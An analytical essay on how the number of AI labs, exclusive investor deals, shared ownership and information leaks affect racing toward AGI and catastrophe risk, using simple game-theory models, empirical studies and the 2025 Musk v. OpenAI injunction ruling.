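Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI's expected arrival forward, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, each firm expects to gain from AGI, and extra resources reduce the risk. Above that number, firms expect to lose from AGI but race anyway, and extra resources increase the risk. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the paper's authors, told the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not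 it raced, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a similar "suicide region", in which competition makes firms deploy as fast as they can despite a negative expected return.

A much simpler model with invented figures, not the one in the paper, gives the same three results and shows how they fit together. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the lab that builds it safely, and a catastrophe costs every lab 50. If a lab puts a share *σ* of its budget into speed, its rate of progress is *σ* times its budget, and its chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins is also *σ*. Labs discount the future at 10% a year. If *W* is what a lab expects to get from the whole race, its best choice is

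*σ* = (100 − *W*)/300

As in Lee and Wilde's model, a lab with good prospects has more to lose by ending the race quickly.

In the table, the labs have equal budgets. If they spent everything on speed, the original pool would produce AGI in ten months on average.

| Labs sharing the pool | Catastrophe probability | Average wait | Catastrophe probability with twice the pool | Average wait with twice the pool |
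|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 60 months | 13.0% | 38 months |
| 2 | 27.6% | 36 months | 26.6% | 19 months |
| 3 | 31.5% | 32 months | 31.2% | 16 months |
| 4 | 33.3% | 30 months | 33.3% | 15 months |
| 5 | 34.4% | 29 months | 34.6% | 14 months |
| 6 | 35.2% | 28 months | 35.4% | 14 months |

The critical number is four, where *W* is exactly zero. More money brings the outcome closer, which raises *W* and makes a lab more careful if it expects to gain, but lowers *W* further and makes the lab less careful if it expects to lose.

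If an exclusive deal closes one lab and the remaining labs take over everything it had, fewer labs share the same pool and the industry moves up one row. Speed and risk both fall, even though each remaining lab is richer. This partly answers the worry that a closed lab's chips and researchers only make its competitors faster. They do make each competitor faster, but in this model not by enough to replace the closed lab's work.

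The result is different if the deal also brings new money into the industry, perhaps because investors like a field with fewer competitors. Going from three labs to two while the pool doubles still lowers the catastrophe probability, from 31.5% to 26.6%, but it cuts the average wait from 32 months to 19, which leaves governments and others outside the labs much less time to prepare. Above the critical number, the new money also cancels some of the safety benefit. Going from six labs to five lowers the probability to 34.4% with the original pool, but only to 34.6% with twice the pool.

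Nobody knows whether the real industry is above or below its critical number. In the simple model, this number is two plus the prize divided by each lab's loss in a catastrophe. With a prize of 100, it would be three if each lab stood to lose 100, and seven if each stood to lose 20. The number depends on how much the people running the labs think they stand to lose, which is hard to measure.

Dziuda told UChicago Harris that a good policy might limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, so they can afford both safety and new capabilities. An exclusive deal could produce a similar result by accident, but the leader would choose which competitor to weaken, and nobody would require it to spend its extra money on safety.

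A year earlier, Polborn, one of Dziuda's co-authors, had reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises when there are at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. All the players choose the same level of activity, even if they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless player determines which levels are possible. Weakening a moderately careful lab would therefore achieve nothing while the most reckless one stayed in the race.

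### When money moves and nobody leaves

The firms in the table above are equally rich, but the formula for *σ* also works for unequal ones. The next table starts with three equal labs and changes their budgets in three ways.

| Change | Leader's share spent on speed | Each rival's share spent on speed | Catastrophe probability | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 31.5% | 31.5% | 32 months |
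| Half of each rival's budget goes to the leader | 25.5% | 33.6% | 28.7% | 35 months |
| Each rival loses half its budget and the leader gains nothing | 29.1% | 32.8% | 31.1% | 48 months |
| The leader's budget doubles and the rivals keep theirs | 28.3% | 32.6% | 30.6% | 25 months |

In every case the leader becomes more careful and the rivals become less careful. Overall risk falls most when money moves from the rivals to the leader, because the leader's chance of winning then rises from a third to 60%.

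If OpenAI's request had any effect, it was probably the one in the third row. OpenAI would have raised the same amount without the request, and the only change would have been that some investors stayed out of xAI or Anthropic. In the example, that delays AGI by more than a year and hardly changes the risk.

The simple model probably understates how dangerous poor labs are, because in it a lab's risk depends only on the share of its budget it spends on safety. Some safety work costs about the same however rich the lab is. Testing whether an AI model can help someone build a weapon takes the same experts at a small lab as at a large one. A lab that loses half its money but still spends the same share on safety may have to drop some tests.

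Bova and colleagues include money differently. In their version of Armstrong and colleagues' race, a lab's capability covers its talent, money and other resources, so moving money from the closest rival to the leader widens the lead by both strengthening the leader and weakening the rival. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster was 70%. Moving 0.1 of capability from the second lab to the leader increases the lead to 0.5 and reduces the chance to 50%. Moving it from a distant third lab instead increases the lead only to 0.4 and reduces the chance to 60%.

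In all these models, the leader spends its extra money only on progress or safety. This is a weakness, because a leader might also spend it on driving a rival out.

### Spending to frighten a rival's backers

Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein modeled this in 1990. An investor funds a company in two stages but can't verify its profits, so the managers could keep the money and report a bad year. To prevent that, the investor threatens not to fund the second stage if the first goes badly. The threat keeps the managers honest, but it also gives a rich competitor a reason to make the first stage go badly.

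Suppose it would be worth $30 billion to a leading lab if a certain rival closed. The rival has a 40% chance of a bad year. If the leader spends an extra $6 billion on lower prices and faster releases, the chance rises to 70%. If the rival's backers always continue after a good year and never after a bad one, the campaign raises the chance that the rival closes by 30 percentage points. That is worth $9 billion to the leader, so the campaign pays. If the backers would continue half the time even after a bad year, the campaign is worth only $4.5 billion, and the leader won't bother. In general, the leader gains if

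(rise in the chance of a bad year) × (difference in the chance of funding after a good year and a bad one) × (value of the rival's exit) > cost

Patient backers therefore protect a company from this treatment, though its managers then have less to fear from reporting poor results.

A company whose backer withdraws can look for another, but exclusive deals can remove that option. In the example, the rival might survive half its bad years by finding a new investor. If all the likely replacements have promised the leader that they won't invest, any bad year closes the rival, and a $6 billion campaign that would otherwise lose money becomes profitable. Exclusivity can therefore raise spending without changing the number of labs, and before any investor has turned a company down. The rival will probably spend more too, since it now has more to lose from a bad year.

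How much of the extra spending counts as racing depends on what the leader buys. If it cuts prices, customers use its models more, which takes up chips that could have trained a new one, so a price war might even slow research. Releasing a better model a few months early is clearly racing, and it is also the most visible way to make a competitor's results for the year look poor.

If the rival closes, the campaign ends and total effort may then fall. If the rival survives, both may go on spending, as Uber and Lyft did. Google and Meta are best able to run such a campaign against an independent lab because they can pay for it out of profits. Neither needs exclusivity promises from investors, though either would benefit from promises that another leader had obtained.

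### What a lead does to restraint

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader uses its lead to be careful, because only finishing first matters and a lab that is comfortably ahead can slow down and still win. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line. Any progress a lab makes raises its own profit and lowers its rival's, so a lead has quite different effects.

In the model's earlier example, racing increased both labs' profits by 20% a year, and safety knowledge advanced at half the labs' top speed. Suppose the 20% consists of a 30% gain from a lab's own progress and a 10% loss from its rival's. If the hazard is constant whenever the labs are ahead of safety knowledge, the formulas imply that labs that are level with each other may either race or keep to the safe pace when the hazard is between 10% and 15% a year.

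Labs that are level with each other and already past the safe point may also stop and wait for safety knowledge to catch up. If they are too far past it, they prefer to keep racing, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth and facing the existing danger for too long.

If one lab is ahead, the follower races at top speed in both kinds of equilibrium. The leader can also race, which preserves its lead, or it can advance at the safe pace until the follower catches up, after which both keep to the safe pace. Whether the leader gives up its lead depends on how large the lead is. With a discount rate of 25% a year and a hazard of 12%, the formulas imply that a leader already at the safe limit will let the follower catch up only if its lead is worth less than about 1.6 years of top-speed progress. This threshold is about 0.7 years at a hazard of 11% and about 4.6 years at 14%.

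So when the hazard is in this middle range, a leader that was willing to wait could stop being willing if an exclusive deal lengthened its lead.

Cutting off the follower's funding completely doesn't help either. Fudenberg and Koh give both labs the same top speed, but their formulas are easy to extend to a follower whose speed no longer depends on anything the leader does. Slowing down alone would then cut the growth of the leader's profits by 15 percentage points, half of the 30% it gets from its own progress. When both labs slow down, each loses only 10 points, because each benefits from the other's restraint. A leader with such a follower therefore slows down only if the hazard is above 15%, while two level labs can both slow down once it reaches 10%.

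The threat of retaliation helps sustain the safe pace between equal labs. In one version of the model, each lab keeps to the safe pace as long as the other does, and both race forever if either breaks away. A lab with no money for chips can't make that threat. Retaliation also depends on noticing the breach in time. If a lab can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can build a lead before its competitor responds. With the figures above and a hazard of 12%, the safe pace survives a delay of up to 3.2 years, but at 11% it survives a delay of only up to 1.4 years.

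Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumed that a firm that stops can't start again. In its model, when the risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. The leader then gains little from having more money than its rival as long as the rival keeps going.

Real labs are probably in both situations at once. They earn money continuously from subscriptions and usage, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but many also expect an enormous reward for being the first to automate AI research, which is more like a finish line. The more a lab cares about that reward, the more a comfortable lead should reduce its incentive to race.

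### What people do when they fall behind

The models with a budget to divide predict that poorer labs will be less careful. A recent experiment looked for something similar in people. For Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people recruited online played a race in pairs, each in the role of a technology company. (The main analysis covers 172 pairs, a few of them with only one usable player.)

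In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and the players split the prize if they were level. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, and a player's actual chance was that maximum multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe.

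Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players were no more cautious when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. In both cases, they chose Unsafe about 56% of the time from the second round onwards. They chose it 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, a condition the researchers added later. Players' general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, did not predict their behaviour either.

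The prize helps to explain why 90% was such a weak deterrent, because a tiny lead wins all of it and can make an occasional Unsafe choice worthwhile despite a large penalty. In a nine-round game where both players always choose Safe, each earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe just once against an opponent who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize by half a step and has only a 10% chance of a setback, so the expected payoff is 99 points.

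The opponent's last move did predict unsafe choices. For players at the average race position who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is much weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about 1.34 times the odds of choosing Unsafe. For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe 58% of the time, being one step further behind corresponds to a rate of about 65%. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it lost significance when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. The pattern also reversed after a player's own Unsafe move, when being further ahead was associated with more unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed,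 and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

The rules may have encouraged trailing players to take risks, since choosing Unsafe could not lead to a setback for a player who lost the race. A lab that will close anyway if it fails to catch up is in much the same position. But the experiment had no disaster that harmed both players, and nobody ran short of money. Players who fell behind still had the same choices as the leader, so the results are better evidence about the effects of losing ground than about the effects of losing funding.

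### When a richer leader slows down and a poorer rival cuts corners

A leader's extra money makes it more careful mainly if it expects to gain a lot from eventually winning and knows that no competitor is close. But money raised from investors doesn't always leave a lab free to wait. A lab with compute commitments as large as Anthropic's needs its revenue to keep growing, and a long pause before a release would put that growth at risk. A leader that turns its new capital straight into leases may be richer but less able to stop. Extra money also does little for safety if the nearest competitor is one that investors can't cut off, such as Google.

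A poorer rival is most tempted to cut corners when it is close enough to the leader for a shortcut to make a difference. A rival that is far behind is more likely to change its business or sell itself, as Inflection and Adept in effect did, or to rent out its chips, as SpaceX has done.

A company close to bankruptcy is more tempted to release an untested system because it can't pay damages with money it doesn't have. In Choi and colleagues' model, the limit below which a single developer releases an untested system is 1/(1 + *L*), where *L* is its liability relative to what a safe system earns. The limit is 50% when *L* is 1. If a developer with that liability would go bankrupt after paying a quarter of it, its effective liability is 0.25 and the limit rises to 80%. An exclusive deal that drained a rival's reserves would make the rival less afraid of lawsuits when it most needed a successful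 release.

This effect is hard to see in how companies behave. xAI failed the Future of Life Institute's safety index even though it had recently raised $20 billion, so its attitude to safety explains the failure better than a lack of money does.

An exclusive deal is probably worst for safety when it leaves a close rival short of money but still in contention. The rival's backers want results from the next model, it has little left to lose in a lawsuit, and the leader can't slow down because the rival might still catch up. A weak deal is more likely to produce this outcome than a strong one, because making a competitor's funding uncertain is much easier than ending it.

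## Shared investors: weaker rivalry and leaking secrets

An investor who promises not to fund a lab's rivals can't own shares in competing labs. Shared ownership might have weakened the labs' rivalry, because an investor with shares in two labs gains little when one beats the other. But a shared investor may also pass secrets between them.

### Counting a rival's profits

Vives (2020), in *Common ownership, market power, and innovation*, sets out the usual way to model this. Managers who act for owners with shares in several competitors maximise

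own profit + *λ* × rivals' profits

If *λ* is 0, the company is an ordinary competitor. If *λ* is 1, it behaves as though it had merged with its rivals.

Suppose two labs compete for a prize *V* in a lottery contest. If one lab spends *x* and the other spends *y*, the first now maximises

*Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x* + *λ*(*Vy*/(*x* + *y*) − *y*)

Each extra dollar a lab spends raises its chance of winning and lowers its rival's by the same amount. If shared investors lead the lab to give its rival's profit a weight of *λ* relative to its own, the lab counts only 1 − *λ* of the gain. It stops spending when (1 − *λ*)*Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1, where *V* is the prize, *x* is the lab's spending and *y* is its rival's. Two equal labs each spend (1 − *λ*)*V*/4. With a prize of $100 billion, each spends $25 billion if *λ* is 0 and $20 billion if it is 0.2.

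With *n* labs, total spending is (1 − *λ*)(*n* − 1)*V*/*n*. Raising *λ* from 0 to 1/(*n* − 1)² lowers total spending as much as removing one lab does. This value of *λ* is 1/4 with three labs and 1/9 with four. If common ownership kept *λ* at 1/9 among four labs, an exclusive deal that ended the common ownership and closed one lab would leave total spending unchanged.

Common ownership also affects safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where enmity measures how much a lab dislikes a rival's safe win. If enmity is 1 when the labs have separate owners, a profit interest lowers it to 1 − *λ*.

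The size of *λ* depends on who controls the lab. In the model Vives uses, managers weigh each shareholder's interests by that shareholder's control. *λ* is a ratio of two sums over all shareholders. The numerator adds up each shareholder's control of the lab times its stake in the rival, and the denominator is the same sum using stakes in the lab.

Suppose one shareholder owns 20% of a lab and none of its rival, ten investors each own 3% of both, and the rest of each lab belongs to people with tiny holdings in that lab alone. If control is proportional to shares, *λ* is 0.009/0.049, or 0.18. If the 20% shareholder makes every decision, *λ* is 0. If control is proportional and that shareholder sells its stake to small holders, *λ* rises to 1, although the ten shared investors still own only 30% of the lab. That last result is hard to believe and shows how sensitive the measure is to assumptions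 about control.

### Research that helps competitors

Shared ownership can also increase research. In *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, López and Vives (2019) modelled companies that do research to cut their production costs, where some of what each company learns also cuts its competitors' costs. When *λ* is higher, companies produce less to keep prices up, so a cost saving applies to fewer units and research is worth less. But each company also counts the savings its research brings to the others, which makes research worth more.

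López and Vives found that, unless demand has an unusual shape, more shared ownership lowers both research and output when little knowledge spills over between companies, and raises both when a lot does. At spillover levels in between, it raises research but lowers output. Vives cites an estimate that the sensitivity of a company's stock of knowledge to other companies' research is 0.4 to 0.5, so spillovers are far from negligible.

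For example, suppose a $10 billion project would save a lab $8 billion and its rival $4 billion. The lab would turn it down if the two had separate owners, but go ahead if *λ* were above one half. Now suppose the project would instead earn the lab $12 billion, including $6 billion taken from its rival's profits. The lab would go ahead if *λ* were 0 but not if it were one half. Shared owners would therefore discourage work that mainly takes business from a competitor and encourage work that helps everyone, which could include safety methods that other labs can copy.

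### Shared shareholders and air fares

The best-known evidence comes from US airlines, whose largest shareholders are often the same few fund managers. *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2017) compared changes in fares on each route with changes in how much the airlines flying it shared owners. It estimated that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been with separate owners. For comparison, the whole industry's net profit margin in 2015 was 4%.

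Shareholders might buy into airlines because they expect fares to rise, so Azar and colleagues also used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another fund manager, Barclays Global Investors. The deal increased ownership concentration more on some routes than on others, and probably no one planned it around air fares. Using this method, they estimated that common ownership raised fares by 10% to 12%.

Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone objected that the measure of common ownership also includes the airlines' market shares, and that these explained the correlation with fares. When they tried to hold market shares fixed, the correlation disappeared. In *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects"* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2022), the original researchers replied that the critics' test did not hold them fixed. If one of two equal airlines left a route, the test set its share to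 zero and left the other's at 50%, so the measure still changed with the number of airlines. With a corrected test, they again found that fares rose with common ownership.

The reply answers that objection, but it doesn't settle which owners matter. *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* links common ownership by the three largest index fund managers to lower fares, and common ownership by other shareholders to higher ones. All these studies also concern prices, and softer price competition would not necessarily mean less racing, because two AI labs that stopped undercutting each other could put the extra profit into research.

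### Investors who drop the slower company

Venture capital is a closer comparison. The proportion of startups that shared an investor with another startup in their industry rose from less than 10% in 1995 to over 50% in 2018, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Common Venture Capital Investors Are Reshaping the Startup Landscape* (2024).

Taylor, Li and Liu (2023), in *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, studied what such investors do when one of their companies pulls ahead. They used 1,045 early-stage drug projects at 481 American startups, 39% of which shared an investor with a close competitor. When a competitor with a shared investor advanced a similar project, the startup that was behind became less likely to advance its own project or raise more venture money.

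Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes how the venture firm NEA backed both Intarcia and Rhythm, which were testing obesity drugs. Rhythm reached the second phase of trials first, in December 2012. NEA then stopped funding Intarcia, which dropped its obesity drug and turned to diabetes. When a shared investor withdrew from a company, other venture firms often didn't replace the money.

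Common ownership can therefore remove companies from the race. A leader would aim an exclusive deal at its most dangerous challenger, whereas a shared investor abandons whichever company has fallen behind. If that company is a distant third, contest models suggest that the leaders' effort will hardly change. If it is only slightly behind, as Intarcia was, the survivor may lose the rival that was pushing it to work harder.

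Taylor and colleagues found stronger effects where research cost more, which is consistent with investors wanting to avoid paying twice for the same work. The effects were also stronger where there was already less competition, which is consistent with investors wanting more market power for the surviving drug. Frontier AI research is extremely expensive and involves few companies, so its investors could have both motives.

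Eldar and Grennan (2023), in *Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth*, reached a more favourable conclusion about shared investors. Between 2000 and 2016, eight American states let companies waive their right to sue investors and directors who took a business opportunity elsewhere. This made it safer for a venture firm to back several startups in one industry. Using data on about 15,000 startups, they found that the laws made a startup 11.8 percentage points more likely to share an investor with another in its industry.

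They then used the laws to estimate the effect of sharing an investor, which was associated with 1.14 additional funding rounds, a large increase given that the median startup raised two. Startups with shared investors also failed less often and were more likely to go public. Eldar and Grennan concede that the laws may have coincided with something else that helped startups. Also, many companies in the same broad industry don't compete directly, so their investors have little reason to choose between them.

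*Strategic Investment in Competitors* (Leccese, 2025) suggests that the timing of investments may also explain the conflicting results. Technology startups whose investor had already backed a competitor raised at least 48% more venture capital than startups with no shared investor. The competitors backed first did worse. When an investor backed both in the same year, both benefited.

The later startups do better partly because investors choose better companies once they know a field. But Leccese also finds that investors give more of their help to the newer company. If AI investors behaved the same way, an older lab such as OpenAI would have reason to object when its backers invested in a younger one, even if those backers kept the older lab's secrets.

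### Whether AI investors have enough influence

Common ownership lets an investor affect a race only if the labs respond to the investor's interests. A critical paper on the FTC's website points out that an owner's incentives have to reach managers, for instance through their pay, and that whether they do is an empirical question.

Azar and colleagues think shared shareholders can weaken competition without giving managers any instructions. A shareholder with a large stake in just one airline would press it to compete harder, while a diversified one may leave managers alone. However, the airline results came from each airline's largest shareholders, and in the drug study the effects were also stronger when the shared investor had a larger stake.

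Most shared investors in AI labs probably have much less influence. Leccese notes that venture firms are usually minority shareholders and can't simply close a company. They can refuse to join its next funding round, which may make other investors doubt the company. But Anthropic named 31 investors in its May 2026 round, so one refusal would have mattered little. Amazon and Google reportedly hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, which would give them little formal power over how fast it works.

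Google's position is unusual because it controls a competing lab. Its stake in Anthropic gives it a reason to restrain its own lab, whether or not it can restrain Anthropic. Suppose Google and Anthropic were the only two competitors in the lottery contest, and Google's stake gave it a *λ* of 0.1 while Anthropic's *λ* stayed at 0. Google would then cut its spending by 10% and Anthropic would barely change its own, so total spending would fall by about 5%.

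Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it also sells them computing power. If a cloud company owned 10% of each lab and made 30 cents of profit on every dollar they spent with it, each extra dollar a lab spent on its computing power to race would cost it 10 cents as a shareholder and earn it 30 cents as a supplier. The shared investors with the most money in AI may therefore want the labs to spend more.

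### What investors pass on

Information can travel through an investor even if the investor has no control over the lab. Startups usually tell venture firms about their technology without a confidentiality agreement, and they have no say in which companies those firms fund next.

Pahnke, McDonald and colleagues (2015), in *Exposed*, studied how sharing an investor with competitors affects a startup's innovation. They examined all 147 venture-backed American startups founded between 1986 and 2007 that made devices for minimally invasive surgery. For each year, they counted how many competitors shared an investor with the startup and how many of its products the US Food and Drug Administration approved. Of the 751 investors, 133 had backed competitors.

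Startups with many of these indirect ties to competitors introduced fewer products than startups with none. The first few ties seemed to do the most harm. People in the industry told the researchers that investors passed along product designs and advice about winning approval. Every venture capitalist interviewed said that some firms backed competitors but denied that their own firm did.

Pahnke and colleagues controlled for a startup's age, funding and patents, but they didn't have a natural experiment like the waiver laws. Investors who back competitors also tend to make many other investments, so their startups may get less attention. Leaks probably explain some of the result, since the harm depended on the startup's relationship with the investor. According to the University of Washington's summary, startups were among the most exposed if the investor had put more money into a competitor,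 or had funded them before any other company in the field.

Eldar and Grennan found benefits from the same flow of information. Shared investors helped startups mainly when an investor's representative sat on the board, especially if that person was also a director of another company. The two studies are compatible because knowledge can help the company that receives it while hurting the company it came from.

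In a race, a leak from the leader to a follower shrinks the lead. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leak that shrinks the lead from 0.3 to 0.2 raises the chance of disaster from 70% to 80%. A leak from a follower to the leader would widen the lead and make the race safer. A leak of safety techniques that let a lab take precautions without slowing down would also make the race safer.

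### Knowing where a rival stands

An investor might reveal how far a lab has got without passing on anything that would help a rival catch up. Armstrong and colleagues found that this can also raise the risk. They compared labs that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with labs that know only their own and labs that know everyone's.

The table applies their formulas to two labs, with µ again measuring how much skill counts.

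| µ | Enmity | Disaster risk if labs know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8.3% | 22.9% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 4.7% | 12.0% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, but a shared investor can't create it. The relevant change is from the fourth column, where labs know only their own capabilities, to the fifth, where they also know each other's. In the fourth, the winner is reckless only if both labs are weak. In the fifth, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close, even if both are strong. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous when skill matters a lot (high µ), but safer when enmity and µ are both low, because a leader that can see it is well ahead has no need to rush.

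This assumes that the lab with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Their model concerns two states developing a dangerous military technology, but it otherwise closely follows Armstrong and colleagues' race. If one state is ahead by *d* after paying for its precautions, its chance of winning is

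1/(1 + e^(−*md*))

Here *m* measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6, and 99% if *m* is 50.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness (*m*) is high, which means above 6 in the example they plot. When decisiveness is lower, luck matters more and two close competitors gain little by cutting precautions, so learning that they are close does less harm. Learning that they are far apart still lets both take more precautions.

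Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two Cold War races. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have slowed that race. In the satellite race, information had the opposite effect. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 publicly showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States sped up its delayed satellite programme. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

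AI labs expect more computing power to produce better models, which suggests that computing power largely decides the race. But they spend most of their research computing on experiments whose results they can't predict, so luck can also matter a lot. Labs can test each other's released models, so they already know roughly how advanced their rivals are. A shared investor would mainly add news of rivals' unreleased models and future computing capacity. That news could alarm a lab if it showed that a competitor was about to catch up, or reassure it if it showed that a feared threat did not exist.

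### Opposed interests or shared secrets

Exclusive deals keep investors from leaking secrets between labs, but they also keep the owners' interests opposed. The formulas for two labs can be used to calculate how much shared profit interest would offset the lost secrecy. If µ is 2 and separately owned labs have an enmity of 1 and know only their own capabilities, the chance of disaster is 33.3%. Shared investors who revealed everything but had no influence would raise it to 41.7%. To bring it back to 33.3%, they would have to give each lab a *λ* of about 0.24. The ten shared investors in the ownership example produced only 0.18, which would leave the risk at 35%.

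If *µ* is 4, the necessary *λ* is about 0.66, far more than minority investors are likely to produce. If *µ* is 1, revealing capabilities does no harm, so any shared interest makes the race safer. These figures leave out leaked research methods, which could shrink the leader's advantage as well as reveal it.

A contract could try to preserve the shared financial interest that weakens rivalry while preventing leaks. OpenAI's 2024 terms, as Altman described them, came close to this by restricting investors' access to information instead of their investments. But an investor who can't see a lab's plans is also poorly placed to restrain it. When venture firms affected their startups' progress, they most often did so from board seats, where they also learned the startups' secrets.

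## How competition law treats these deals

American law generally lets an investor own minority stakes in two competing companies. A promise not to invest in one of them is easier to challenge, because it is an agreement that limits competition. The main statute on such agreements, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court reads this as a ban on unreasonable restraints only, because a literal reading would outlaw most business agreements, including an office lease, which stops the landlord from renting the same office to someone else.

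### What makes an agreement unreasonable

Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, called per se violations, without asking what effect they had. The standard example is price fixing between competitors. Courts judge nearly everything else under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show, with evidence about the particular market, that the agreement harmed competition there. The defendant can answer that the agreement had business benefits. These cases take years, and plaintiffs rarely win them.

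A plaintiff challenging an exclusive investment deal may try to classify it as a group boycott, which can be a per se violation. In a classic boycott, competitors act together to deprive another competitor of something it needs. OpenAI and Anthropic would be doing this if they agreed to press their investors to refuse xAI. In a "hub-and-spoke" boycott, one powerful company presses several suppliers to refuse its competitor, but the per se rule applies only if the suppliers also agreed with one another. The clothing retailer Honey Bum lost a case against its competitor Fashion Nova in 2023 because it could not show that the vendors it accused of boycotting it had made such an agreement. Investors supply an AI lab with capital, so if ten funds separately promise OpenAI not to invest in xAI, and have no understanding with each other, the rule of reason applies.

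This conflicts with the economics of naked exclusion, in which a leader can buy promises most cheaply when investors don't talk to each other, because communication between them usually protects the rival. So a leader that approaches investors one at a time uses one of the most effective methods and avoids the strictest legal rule. A promise that binds only if enough other investors make it would be riskier for the leader, because each investor would know it was joining a common plan. In 1939 the Supreme Court inferred an agreement among eight film distributors after a cinema chain sent them all the same letter of demands, which named every recipient.

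Courts applying the rule of reason usually ask how much of the market an exclusive contract closes to competitors. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), a federal appeals court put the usual minimum for a Section 1 violation at roughly 40% or 50%. In the earlier example, where ten investors have $6 billion each and a rival needs $30 billion, the leader has to sign six investors to block the rival. That closes off 60% of the capital, enough to meet the standard. But a fixed percentage is a poor guide when a rival needs most of the available capital. If the rival needs $50 billion, the leader can block it by signing just two investors, which closes off only 20% of the capital but leaves only $48 billion.

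Section 1 also requires some kind of agreement. A company can tell investors its preferences, and an investor who complies purely out of self-interest has not necessarily agreed to anything. As Hu and colleagues described it, OpenAI's 2024 request was not legally binding, so xAI would have to show that investors agreed to it rather than simply complying for their own reasons.

### The 2025 order in Musk v. OpenAI

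Musk and xAI alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had issued a "fund no competitors" edict to investors. They asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until trial. To get one, they had to show that they would probably win, that they would probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favoured them. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused the injunction in March 2025. She first ruled that Musk could not bring this claim himself because he had shown no harm of his own, which left xAI as the only plaintiff to consider.

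xAI relied on three news articles, from the Financial Times, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal. News reports are hearsay, meaning that they repeat what somebody told a reporter, and the other side can't question that person in court. A judge may consider hearsay at this early stage, but Gonzalez Rogers gave the articles little weight. Even if they were accurate, they didn't describe a group boycott. They mentioned Microsoft only in passing, as an investor, and xAI had no other evidence that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to cut off its funding. Their close business relationship did not prove it.

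xAI also admitted that it could not provide a declaration from a single investor. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI made no demand, since an investor who hopes for shares in OpenAI's next round has an obvious reason not to testify against it. If the claim goes forward, xAI could compel investors to hand over documents and answer questions. The judge added that the declarations xAI filed late would not have changed the result, because they either described the general habits of investors or were hearsay themselves.

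xAI had a fallback argument under the rule of reason. Some boycotts are easier to condemn if they cut a competitor off from something it needs to compete, if the company behind them is dominant, and if they have no plausible benefit for efficiency. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that xAI had "woefully failed" to provide evidence on all these points.

On the last point, OpenAI argued that investors give better advice if they can see confidential information, but that an investor closely involved with a competitor could misuse it. xAI did not rebut this. The argument supports an information clause like Altman's, but not a promise from an investor who had seen nothing confidential. The judge said only that there were several possible justifications and took no position on the facts.

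To show irreparable harm, xAI could point to only one investor who had reportedly turned it down, and it had raised more than $11 billion. It argued that the first AI company to get ahead gains a lasting advantage, so money can't later repair the damage from a delay in funding. Its only evidence was a remark by Microsoft's chief executive that OpenAI had enjoyed a "two-year lead". The judge found this too little to support such a broad claim, especially given xAI's own success.

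The order did not settle whether OpenAI made exclusivity a condition of investing, or whether such a condition would be illegal. Gonzalez Rogers called the eventual outcome "debatable". She also did not define the market in which a court should measure the effect, although that definition could decide the case. The funds in OpenAI's $6.6 billion round might hold a small share of all the money that investors could put into AI, but make up a large share of the venture firms able to lead a multibillion-dollar round for a new lab.

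### What became of the antitrust claims

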